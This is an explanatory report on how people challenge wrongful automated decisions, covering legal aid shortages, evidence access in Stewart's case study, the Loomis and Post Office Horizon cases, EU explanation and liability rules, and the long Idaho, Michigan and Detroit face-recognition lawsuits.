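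Most of the fall in eligibility for legal aid came before the 2012 Act, though sources differ on the dates. Newman and Robins report that 80% of the population could qualify in 1980, 29% in 2007, and possibly as few as 20% since. Jana gives the 80% figure for 1949, when the scheme began, and says the share was below half in the 1990s. The Act removed subjects from a scheme that already excluded most people, so a person on an ordinary wage whose benefit was wrongly stopped would probably not have qualified for legal aid in 2010 either.

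### Eligible people who cannot find a lawyer

People who pass all three tests may still be unable to find a lawyer. The Administrative Justice Council's *Addressing Disadvantage in the Administrative Justice System (AJS)* (November 2025) cites Law Society maps from 2024 showing that 85% of people in England and Wales have no legal aid provider for welfare benefits in their local authority area. The figure is 63% for immigration and 44% for housing. The council argues that distance matters more for legal aid than for most services because the people who qualify are the least able to pay for a long journey.

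One would expect few firms to offer benefits work, since so little of it is left in the scheme. Burrows and Domínguez count providers of any civil legal aid and find that 3.5 million people live in an area without one. Those areas tend to be rural and less deprived, and the researchers warn that low provision there may partly reflect low demand.

But counts of providers can also overstate supply, because a firm with a contract may have no time for new clients. The Public Law Project tested this in immigration law. Every fortnight for six months, it contacted all the firms officially listed as willing to take clients from south-west England, and on average 11% had room. Law centres, which are charities that employ lawyers, also lack capacity. According to the Law Gazette, the largest one received 25% more enquiries in 2025 than in 2023 and turned away 10.5% more people. Across the network,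 only about one in five people whom law centres cannot help find help elsewhere.

The council traces the shortage mainly to money. Legal aid rates are worth about half what they were in the 1990s, and in a 2024 study of housing and family law, 82% of the providers sampled were losing money on the work. The government has since raised the housing and immigration rates, but the Public Law Project pointed out in September 2025 that the new rates would apply only to new cases, and that firms bill for cases when they close them. Jana adds that lawyers spend up to a quarter of their day on administration they cannot charge for.

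Lawyers and their other clients therefore pay part of the cost. The immigration firm needs to average £70 an hour. It earns £88 an hour for private work and £52 for legal aid, so it needs an hour of private work for every hour of legal aid. A benefits specialist can't subsidise legal aid this way, because people who live on benefits do not become private clients.

Charities meet some of the need. The Ministry of Justice is giving just over £6 million to 60 advice organisations in 2025–26, or about £100,000 each, which might pay for two or three advisers. University law clinics advised or referred about 20,000 people in 2023, but only one in ten of the clinics that supplied figures offers representation. The council heard that services with no spare capacity sent some people on to others that were also full, and that these people got a single session of advice at each. Advisers also told it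 that some appellants gave up because the procedure overwhelmed them. The council could not say how many people seek advice but find none, because there is little data on them.

The council uses the term "disadvantage" instead of "vulnerable" because "vulnerable" can suggest that the fault lies in the person. Money remains the surest way to overcome that disadvantage, and some people start with more money than others.

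### The American justice gap

Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to local legal aid organisations, generally limits help to people with incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty line, or about $19,600 a year for someone living alone in 2025. Its report *The Justice Gap* (2022) found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them.

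This is a broader measure than the British counts of cases and providers because it includes people who never asked for help. People sought legal help for only about a quarter of these problems. Among those who did not, nearly half cited worries about cost. Part of the remaining gap comes from people who do not see their problem as legal. More funding would reach people whom legal aid offices turn away sooner than people who never contact them. Many people are turned away, since the offices could not fully help with 71% of the problems brought to them.

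### A wrongly claimed debt of £1,000

Suppose a lender's software mixes up two customers and demands £1,000 from someone who owes nothing. The customer disputes the debt, but the lender insists, so the customer asks a court to declare that nothing is owed. A careful lawyer might need 15 hours: two to meet the client and read the letters, four to get the lender's records, four to write the case, and five to prepare for the hearing and attend it. An expert might need eight hours to work out what the software did. The table uses the immigration firm's three hourly rates for the lawyer and an assumed £100 an hour for the expert.

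| Lawyer's hourly rate | Lawyer, 15 hours | Expert, 8 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £52 (legal aid) | £780 | £800 | £1,580 |
| £70 (break-even) | £1,050 | £800 | £1,850 |
| £88 (private) | £1,320 | £800 | £2,120 |

A private client also pays £155 in court fees, which brings the total to £2,275. A client who wins can recover the court fees and £750 for the expert, but is still £1,370 out of pocket, which is £370 more than paying the false debt. A client who loses pays the £2,275 and the £1,000 debt.

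A lawyer who offered to work for a share of the proceeds would do no better, because winning cancels a bill and produces no money to share. If the client promised half of the £1,000 saved and had a 60% chance of winning, the lawyer could expect £300, which pays for a little over four hours at the break-even rate. To cover both the 15 hours and the expert on these terms, the debt would have to be about £6,200. An investor who funds lawsuits has the same problem, so funders look for claims they can pool. Meanwhile, a lender that has sent the same wrong demand to 10,000 people can cancel the debt of everyone who has a lawyer and collect from the rest.

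An American rule on lawyers' fees can change this result. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers errors in credit reports, requires a company that breaks it to pay a successful consumer's reasonable legal fees. The lawyer's pay therefore need not depend on the size of the debt, though it still depends on winning. A lawyer who wins 60% of such cases and needs to average £70 an hour must recover about £117 an hour in the cases that succeed. This favours clients with strong evidence.

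Now suppose the £1,000 is a benefit overpayment that a British government department has miscalculated. The claimant can appeal to a tribunal that charges no fee and cannot order the loser to pay the other side's costs. The judge can ask the questions a lawyer would have asked, and the claimant can reclaim some travel, childcare and lost earnings. The money at risk drops from more than £2,000 to almost nothing. Tribunals changed the original decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the benefit appeals they decided between January and March 2025, according to the Administrative Justice Council. An appeal is clearly worthwhile for anyone with the time and nerve to bring one.

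The claimant still has to do the lawyer's 15 hours of work, though, and will be slower. If that takes 25 hours, the time is worth about £318 at the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71, nearly a third of the debt. Usually nobody does the eight hours of expert work. A tribunal can cancel the debt because a payslip contradicts the department's figure, without anyone finding out why the software got it wrong, so the next person with the same error has to start again. There is no such tribunal for a dispute with a lender, a landlord's screening company or a business that has leaked someone's data.

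If the claimant loses and appeals to the Upper Tribunal, legal aid becomes possible. The £208 fee covers about three hours of work at the firm's break-even rate. Under terms the government agreed in 2025, a firm can claim its actual costs once they pass £624, which takes just over 12 hours at £52 an hour. The firm therefore earns about £17 an hour on a 12-hour case but the full £52 an hour on a 13-hour case.

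## Why is it hard to prove that an automated decision was wrong?

Lawyers and experts can do little for a client without evidence to examine. Organisations often give reasons for their decisions, and some laws require them to, but those reasons are not evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) illustrates the difference with a person who learns only that "your risk score was 0.73".

### A score of 0.73

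A person who is given only a score can't tell whether it is correct. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.60. Its software starts everybody at 0.20 and adds 0.15 for each missed payment and 0.08 for each recent loan application. A customer with three missed payments and one application scores 0.73. If two of the missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name, the correct score is 0.43 and the lender should have made the loan.

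The customer can discover the mix-up only by seeing the inputs. To prove that it mattered, the customer also needs the weights, or a chance to run the software again with the right data. If the lender had wrongly recorded the loan application instead, the correct score would have been 0.65, and the lender could have replied that it would have refused anyway. A customer who suspects that the formula is unfair to some group can't settle the question with the formula and their own file, and would need to know how other people scored. Stewart's terms for these three uses of evidence are verification, testing and comparison.

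The lender could also have written that it refused the loan because of "missed payments and recent credit applications". This explanation is clear and would satisfy many laws that require reasons, but it would not show whether the applicant or someone else had missed the payments.

### Five ways a challenge fails

Stewart sorts the obstacles to a challenge into five types:

- Opacity: the person never learns why the decision went against them.
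- Explanation without evidence: the person gets a reason but cannot check it.
- Evidence without a forum: the person can show the mistake but has nowhere to take it.
- A forum without standards: an appeal exists, but the reviewers can decide as they like.
- Standards without remedies: the challenge succeeds and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on the file.

One case can involve several of these. Mary Louis could not check her score, and even with evidence she would have had to go to court to present it. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity and neglect the other four. The list covers only people who already know about the decision, so it leaves out those who never notice a harm.

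### Stewart's 168 cases

To find out whether access to evidence is linked to success, Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone. The cases cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms, and 36 of them come from outside the United States. Stewart searched legal databases, enforcement actions by American regulators, academic surveys, journalism and campaign groups' case lists.

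Stewart classed access as full when challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue what would have happened with different inputs. Access was partial when they had the outputs or could infer a pattern. A case counted as a success if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the challenger, a court order to change something, or a formal finding by a regulator.

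| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. That one case involved a wave of unemployment claims wrongly blocked in California in 2021, which the state unblocked after a public outcry. Cases without access were also much more likely to be still running, perhaps because the parties were fighting over the evidence.

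Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations had given. Among challengers with access to evidence, 94% succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four people got a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. That is a very small sample, but these cases are the most relevant to the person with the 0.73.

Litigants with more resources also tended to have better access to evidence. According to Stewart, government agencies and public interest organisations had access in all 85 of their resolved cases. Outside the platform cases, people with private lawyers won all 17 cases in which they had evidence and 1 of the 8 in which they did not.

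### How far to trust the figures

Stewart calls the findings diagnostic and doesn't claim that access causes success. This caution is necessary because the results would look the same if strong cases won 93% of the time and weak ones 9%, whatever the challenger had seen, and judges ordered disclosure only in strong cases. Lawyers also turn down cases they cannot prove, and defendants may settle to keep embarrassing documents out of court.

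Stewart's measure of access makes this worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. But challengers with specific claims have a better case to begin with, so the measure partly reflects the strength of their argument. Stewart coded all the cases alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that a second reader would have agreed.

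The definition of success leaves out most of the people in this field. A claimant who gets a £1,000 debt cancelled falls far below the $50,000 minimum for settlements. Stewart acknowledges that administrative appeals are probably missing, which would exclude the British benefit appeals that claimants win without seeing any software. Some of the successes had no individual challenger, such as Amazon's decision to drop a recruitment tool after an internal audit.

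The figures are also inconsistent. The main results contain 120 resolved cases, 11 of them without access, while the test of explanations contains 121, 13 of them without access. In an appendix, 85 of 89 well-resourced litigants had access, and the four without it all lost. The appendix also shows private clients without evidence winning 1 of 9 cases, not 1 of 8. The full list of cases marks 38 as having no access, compared with 28 in the main results. Three cases that Stewart discusses as defeats despite access, including a claim about LinkedIn's salary estimates, are marked in that list as having no access.

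The six platform cases are more troubling because Stewart records them all as having full access, although American courts dismissed these lawsuits before the companies had to hand over documents. Stewart attributes their failure to Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Counting these cases as ones without access would change the totals to 101 successes out of 103 with evidence and 1 out of 17 without. This would widen the gap but remove the study's main example of people who had the evidence and still lost.

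Lack of evidence does not explain all 13 defeats without access on the full list either. In three, courts sent Uber or Lyft drivers to private arbitration, and in two, a campaign group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which took no action. By Stewart's own classification, these five look more like failures of forum.

The gap remains despite these errors. Correcting any one of them would move only a few cases, while nearly everyone on one side won and nearly everyone on the other lost. The study can't show how many of the people who lost would have won if they had seen the evidence, and that number matters most for reform. Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system with altered inputs before they sue.

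### State v. Loomis

The best-known of the defeats without access is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car that someone had used in a shooting. Before sentencing, the court received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made the program treated its weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how it had turned his record and his answers into scores. (Idaho used the same defence when disabled people asked how a formula had cut their care budgets.)

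Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check whether the scores were accurate. The court rejected his appeal, holding that he could compare the questions and answers in the report with what he knew about himself, that the scores were only one consideration among several, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without them. It required future reports to carry written warnings, including that the company kept its method secret and that some studies had questioned how the program classified minority offenders. The warnings might make a judge more careful, but they do not give a defendant the information needed to check a score. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

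The court upheld the use of COMPAS roughly on the ground that Loomis could verify enough of his score, whereas Stewart writes that it did so because he could not verify it. Like the applicant in the loan example, who could find the two missed payments that were not theirs, Loomis could have found errors in his data but could not have shown how they affected his score. Since he had the inputs and the outputs, Stewart's definitions should probably have put him in the group with partial access.

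### Errors that a person's own file does not reveal

The Wisconsin court's reasoning works only if the likely mistake is a wrong fact about the person. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail*, examined 71 federal and state court dockets in which Americans contested algorithmic decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. The errors arose when agencies turned statutory requirements into code, and they came from flawed data, poor design choices and limits inherent in the systems. Gules-Guctas concludes that such errors are a problem of governance and that agencies cannot rely on fixing them afterwards.

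People who check their own files mainly find errors in the data. A Robodebt recipient who asked for the inputs would have found a correct annual income and a correct record of benefits paid, because the mistake was in the rule that averaged that income over the year. Payslips could disprove a particular debt, but only a ruling against the averaging rule could help people who had thrown their payslips away.

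The 71 dockets include only cases that somebody was able to bring, so they can't show which kind of error is most common. Design errors may well be over-represented because they affect many people at once and so attract lawyers. A mix-up over one person's wages will more often end with a corrected record or with the person giving up.

### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Previously, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament repealed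 it in 1999.

A defendant can rebut the presumption that the software worked by showing that it may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. Showing a possible fault is difficult because the evidence is usually inside the system. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a person is unlikely to have that evidence without access to the computer system.

The Post Office scandal shows that people can be convicted of crimes when they cannot prove that software was wrong. The Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches for shortfalls that existed only in its accounting software, Horizon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. They could not explain where the money had gone because none was missing, and they could not see the records of Horizon's faults.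 Fujitsu, which supplied the software, kept a log of known errors. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing this log, even in the group lawsuit that exposed the faults in 2019. In 2024, Parliament quashed convictions from the Horizon years.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about the system when he first raised it, and that campaigners and former users had to piece the details together. The Post Office is nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

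The government asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025. It proposed to reconsider the presumption for output that software generates, such as accounts or automated fraud detection, but not for things a device records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In March 2026 a group of peers tried to abolish the presumption entirely. Under their amendment, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew the amendment because they expected the justice minister to deal with the matter in the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, so the presumption remained in force.

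Ministers have worried that a stricter rule for computer evidence would clog the courts. In 2024 one objected that changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on such evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence so widespread cannot be allowed to remain "above the law". Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the current minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. Parallel Parliament records his remark that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. His summary of the three legal systems is very short and comes from an advocate of reform, but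 it weakens the argument that a stricter rule is unworkable.

Changing the burden of proof might not be enough. Kidron also asked how someone who suffers from a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". If defendants still have to raise a plausible doubt first, they will need the error logs at least as much as that change.

It is less clear whether the presumption matters in civil cases, where people usually dispute debts and credit scores. Mayer Brown says that Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. Kidron told the Lords that the assumption applies in both civil and criminal law (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). She may have meant judges' older habit of assuming that ordinary instruments work unless given a reason to doubt it. The practical difference is probably small for a customer with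 a wrong credit score, because a civil claimant has to prove the claim anyway.

### What European law provides

People in the European Union have stronger rights to an explanation than Americans do, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has recently extended them. The first of its two main rulings, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions, much as SafeRent blamed the landlord in the Louis case.

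The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated, and the scoring company, which did know, had not made the lending decision. The court did not specify exactly how strongly a bank must rely on a score, and lenders will probably insist that their staff consider other factors too. Stewart also points out that the court did not consider whether people may test the system.

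The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

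This is an improvement for the customer who scored 0.73. Article 15 already gives access to the data, which would reveal the two missed payments that belong to someone else. If the lender also had to disclose that a customer with one missed payment would have scored 0.43, the customer would have nearly proved the case. The customer would still depend on the lender to choose which variations to describe and to calculate them honestly. The ruling does not give the customer other people's results, so it does little to help prove discrimination.

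The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot have a law that always puts the secret first. This is better than Loomis's position because someone independent at least sees the method, but it helps only people who reach an authority or a court. British courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it.

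Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers cases where an official or loan officer made the final decision. But the person doesn't receive the data or the model, and the organisation may have bought the system from someone else and understand it poorly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes public benefits, credit scoring, recruitment and policing, but doesn't mention tenant screening by name.

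The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date under *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026. However, the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same month for the obligations on those systems. A bank that refuses a loan before then can argue that its system is not yet high-risk in law, so it would be prudent to treat December 2027 as the date when the right becomes usable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervision, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

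The EU's strongest rules on evidence are in the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove what the court presumes.

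These rules would help the customer with the 0.73, but the directive does not cover that kind of loss. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count on their own. Someone who develops a diagnosed depression after losing a benefit might possibly have a claim, if they could also show that the software was unsafe in the directive's sense. The directive offers no compensation for the loss of the loan, the flat or the benefit itself. It also does not cover systems that were on the market before the date.

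A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on somebody's fault, which could have included discrimination by a recruitment tool. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed in some cases that the fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to go to court and make a plausible case before seeing any of this evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. A refused borrower or job applicant who needs more than the GDPR provides therefore has to rely on national rules of procedure. In Germany, for example, these give claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American discovery does.

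## How long do court challenges take, and what does the wait do to people?

Better rules on evidence help only people who can keep a case going until a judge applies them. Three well-documented American cases have lasted from four to more than fourteen years. They concern care budgets for disabled people in Idaho, false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan, and Detroit police's arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

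| | Idaho care budgets | Michigan fraud findings | Robert Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | July 2011 | 2013 to 2015 | January 2020 |
| Lawsuit | January 2012 | 2015 | April 2021 |
| Main ruling | March 2016 | July 2022 | None (the city settled) |
| Redress for individuals | Court order restored budgets early in the case | Payments from early 2024 | $300,000 in 2024 |
| Correction of the system | Several more years, as of March 2026 | Changes in 2015, new software planned for 2025 | New police rules in 2024 |

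### Fourteen years in Idaho

In Idaho, Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for home help for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Each year an assessor records what a person needs help with, such as eating or using the toilet, and software calculates a budget from the answers. It starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. On 1 July 2011 the state sent notices cutting people's budgets without properly explaining why.

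*K.W. v. Armstrong* was filed on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's case summary. The court blocked the cuts while the case went on, and later extended this protection to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the extension in June 2015 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the software was too unreliable to be constitutional. The state had started with the records of 3,512 people and could use only 733, about one in five. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The department that ran the programme estimated that the software set too low a budget for up to 15% of people, but it had never checked how many had received one. When staff used to review budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People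 presumably asked for a review when their budget looked too low, so this isn't the software's overall error rate. The department had abolished these reviews, which had been a quick way to correct individual mistakes.

Idaho agreed to replace the software, and the judge approved the settlement in January 2017. The two sides aimed to finish by 2019. The state missed that date, then missed the judge's new deadline of June 2022. The replacement it had chosen came with a manual that the publisher would not let disabled people see. The court ruled in August 2023 that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

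In March 2025, the District Court held the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) and ordered it to pay the class's lawyers for a year of monitoring. The judge refused to make the plaintiffs' requested changes to the interim rules because they would have further delayed the new software. After more than thirteen years on the case, the judge wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

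By September 2025 Idaho had narrowed its options to three assessment tools and expected to pick one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. In March 2026 a senior official said introducing the new tool and the services tied to it would take several years, because the department first had to procure a contract (Idaho Senate Health & Welfare Committee, *Minutes*, 2026).

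Meanwhile, people keep the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, as the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains. They have waited fourteen years for a fair formula but haven't had to wait for their care, so the delay has done less harm than its length suggests. However, the protection does not seem to have sped up the reform, and it secures only people's approved budgets, not the supply of carers.

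The delay has begun to hurt carers. In 2022 the legislature funded new services under the settlement, but when the reform stalled, the state used the money to raise its payments to care providers. In 2026 lawmakers cut those payments by $21.8 million from July, and some argued that the raises had been meant for services that never started. The Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) quotes the owner of one care company, who had used the 2022 money to raise her staff's pay from $12 to $18 an hour and warned that further cuts would probably close the company.

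### Nearly nine years in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced fraud-detection software called MiDAS after the 2008 recession left it billions of dollars in debt to the federal government. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the software wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and that its error rate reached 93%. The state stopped people's benefits, took money from their wages and seized their tax refunds. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and in 2024 some were still failing credit checks. When lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

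The group action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, began in 2015, and the parties spent seven years arguing largely about whether it could go ahead. People had six months to start a claim of this kind against the state. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the state took a person's money, which allowed the case to continue but excluded people who had lost money earlier. In July 2022 the same court held that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The legislature set aside $20 million that September, and the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a settlement in October, noting that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people eligible for payment.

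Members of the class then had to return forms by April 2023. The court gave its final approval on 29 January 2024, and payments were due by the end of March. About 3,000 people, 7.5% of those accused, shared the money, receiving at most about $6,700 each on average. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that all of them would get back more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). The judge congratulated the lawyers on the result for "all of those that you were able to properly represent" (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

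That qualification applies to most of the people accused. The state refunded some of the money during the case, but Carr reports that many people spent their refunds on legal fees from their appeals. Refunds also did not restore houses that people had already lost. The agency changed its process in 2015, so new claimants did not have to wait for the lawsuit to end. In 2024, however, it was still using the old software, which it hoped to replace by 2025.

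### Arrests after a face match

Detroit police arrested Williams on his front lawn in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case within two weeks. He sued in April 2021. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. It also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used face recognition software to get a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

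During those four and a half years, other people were still at risk of the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after another false match. The police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and not the technology. The officers may well have investigated poorly, but a rule like the one in Williams's settlement is designed to stop officers from treating a match as proof.

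Williams spent most of the wait at home. Angela Lipps's lawsuit may be quicker than his, but she had lost her home and car before she could bring it. The harm therefore depends more on what happens to the person in the first few weeks than on how long the case takes.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI and other algorithms. The researchers found 296 results by searching the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", then added cases from two academic collections and the news. After removing duplicates and applying their first filters, they had 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing different. One researcher coded every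 case and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence.

They found six ways in which organisations respond:

- Denying responsibility. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected the argument.
- Denying or playing down the harm. When Arkansas introduced software to set hours of home care, officials pointed out that some people had gained hours, although nearly half had suffered large cuts.
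- Restricting challenges. Arkansas also argued that people had to finish the agency's own appeals before they could sue, and lost on that point too.
- Defending the system. Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, called the algorithm that set school-leavers' exam grades in 2020 "robust".
- Secrecy. Idaho called its formula a trade secret, and the insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose in a lawsuit over refused medical cover.
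- Conceding little, or late. Amazon kept up its monitoring of warehouse workers in France while it appealed against a regulator's fine.

Pi and colleagues argue that denial works as a delaying tactic even when it fails, because people with little money have to spend time and effort proving that the harm happened. The Workday and Arkansas arguments are good examples, since both lost but somebody had to pay a lawyer to answer them. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers had earned more than $400,000 in fees by 2016, and the judge said the state had fought them on every issue.

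It is harder to justify calling a delay strategic, as Pi and colleagues do with Idaho's. The judge who examined the department's conduct in 2025 found that it had made serious efforts to comply. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had evaluated the replacement tool before the department chose it, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual was public. The department's fault was postponing the new system on its own authority instead of asking the court for more time. Public documents can show how long an organisation took but rarely why, so the category of strategic delay probably includes both obstruction and ordinary failure.

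### Why some disputes end quickly

Pi and colleagues give four examples of disputes that ended in the year they began. Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left frontline staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The British government withdrew its exam grades. An American charity for people with eating disorders shut down a chatbot that had given harmful answers, and a South Korean company did the same with one called Lee-Luda. In each case people could see the harm at once and knew who had caused it, and the organisation had a ready alternative. The British government could fall back on the grades that teachers had already given. Idaho had no substitute ready, because a new budget system requires reassessing thousands of people.

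The four are only examples. The study's list marks 13 of the 43 cases as ending in the year they began, 14 as lasting between one and eight years, and 16 as unresolved. Three of the 13 ended with no real result, including a hunger strike outside an AI company, so an early end is not always a success. The durations are also rough. The list gives zero years for a dispute over unpaid wages at McDonald's, but according to the accompanying summary, workers sued in 2014 and proceedings continue.

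Five of the listed cases concern public benefits or publicly funded care, in Arkansas, Idaho, Missouri, Jordan and the Netherlands. All five lasted at least five years, and some Dutch parents are still waiting for compensation. Missouri's case is a partial exception, because advocates found the errors before the state started using the algorithm. The faster cases involved hospital doctors, school-leavers whose situation had national attention, and users of chatbots that a company could switch off quickly. The study does not discuss this difference, and five cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the view that claimants who depend on an agency have less power to hurry it.

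Pi and colleagues relied on public sources and acknowledge that their cases lean towards those that drew publicity. This could bias the durations in either direction. Publicity puts pressure on organisations to settle, which would make these cases shorter than usual, but long lawsuits also get more news coverage than short ones. A benefit claimant who gets a wrong decision reversed in six weeks, or gives up after six weeks, will not appear in the study, so we can't use it to estimate how long a typical challenge takes.

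### The reasons for taking time

Some of the delay in these cases protected the people harmed. In Michigan, fifteen months passed between the announcement of the settlement and its final approval. In that time the lawyers had to notify class members and let them file claims, opt out or object, and the judge heard from one woman whose claim had been denied. Idaho's settlement requires the state to consult people with disabilities, in plain language, before it chooses a tool, and to test the new system. Without these steps, the state could have met its deadline with another bad formula.

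Funding can also cause delays. Michigan's agency could not pay until the legislature approved the funds. Idaho accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the federal government wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side while the conditions on that money lasted. The department thought two assessments would burden disabled people, so it postponed the new one until after March 2024. The judge thought this concern was reasonable but noted that the department had not tried to find money to run both.

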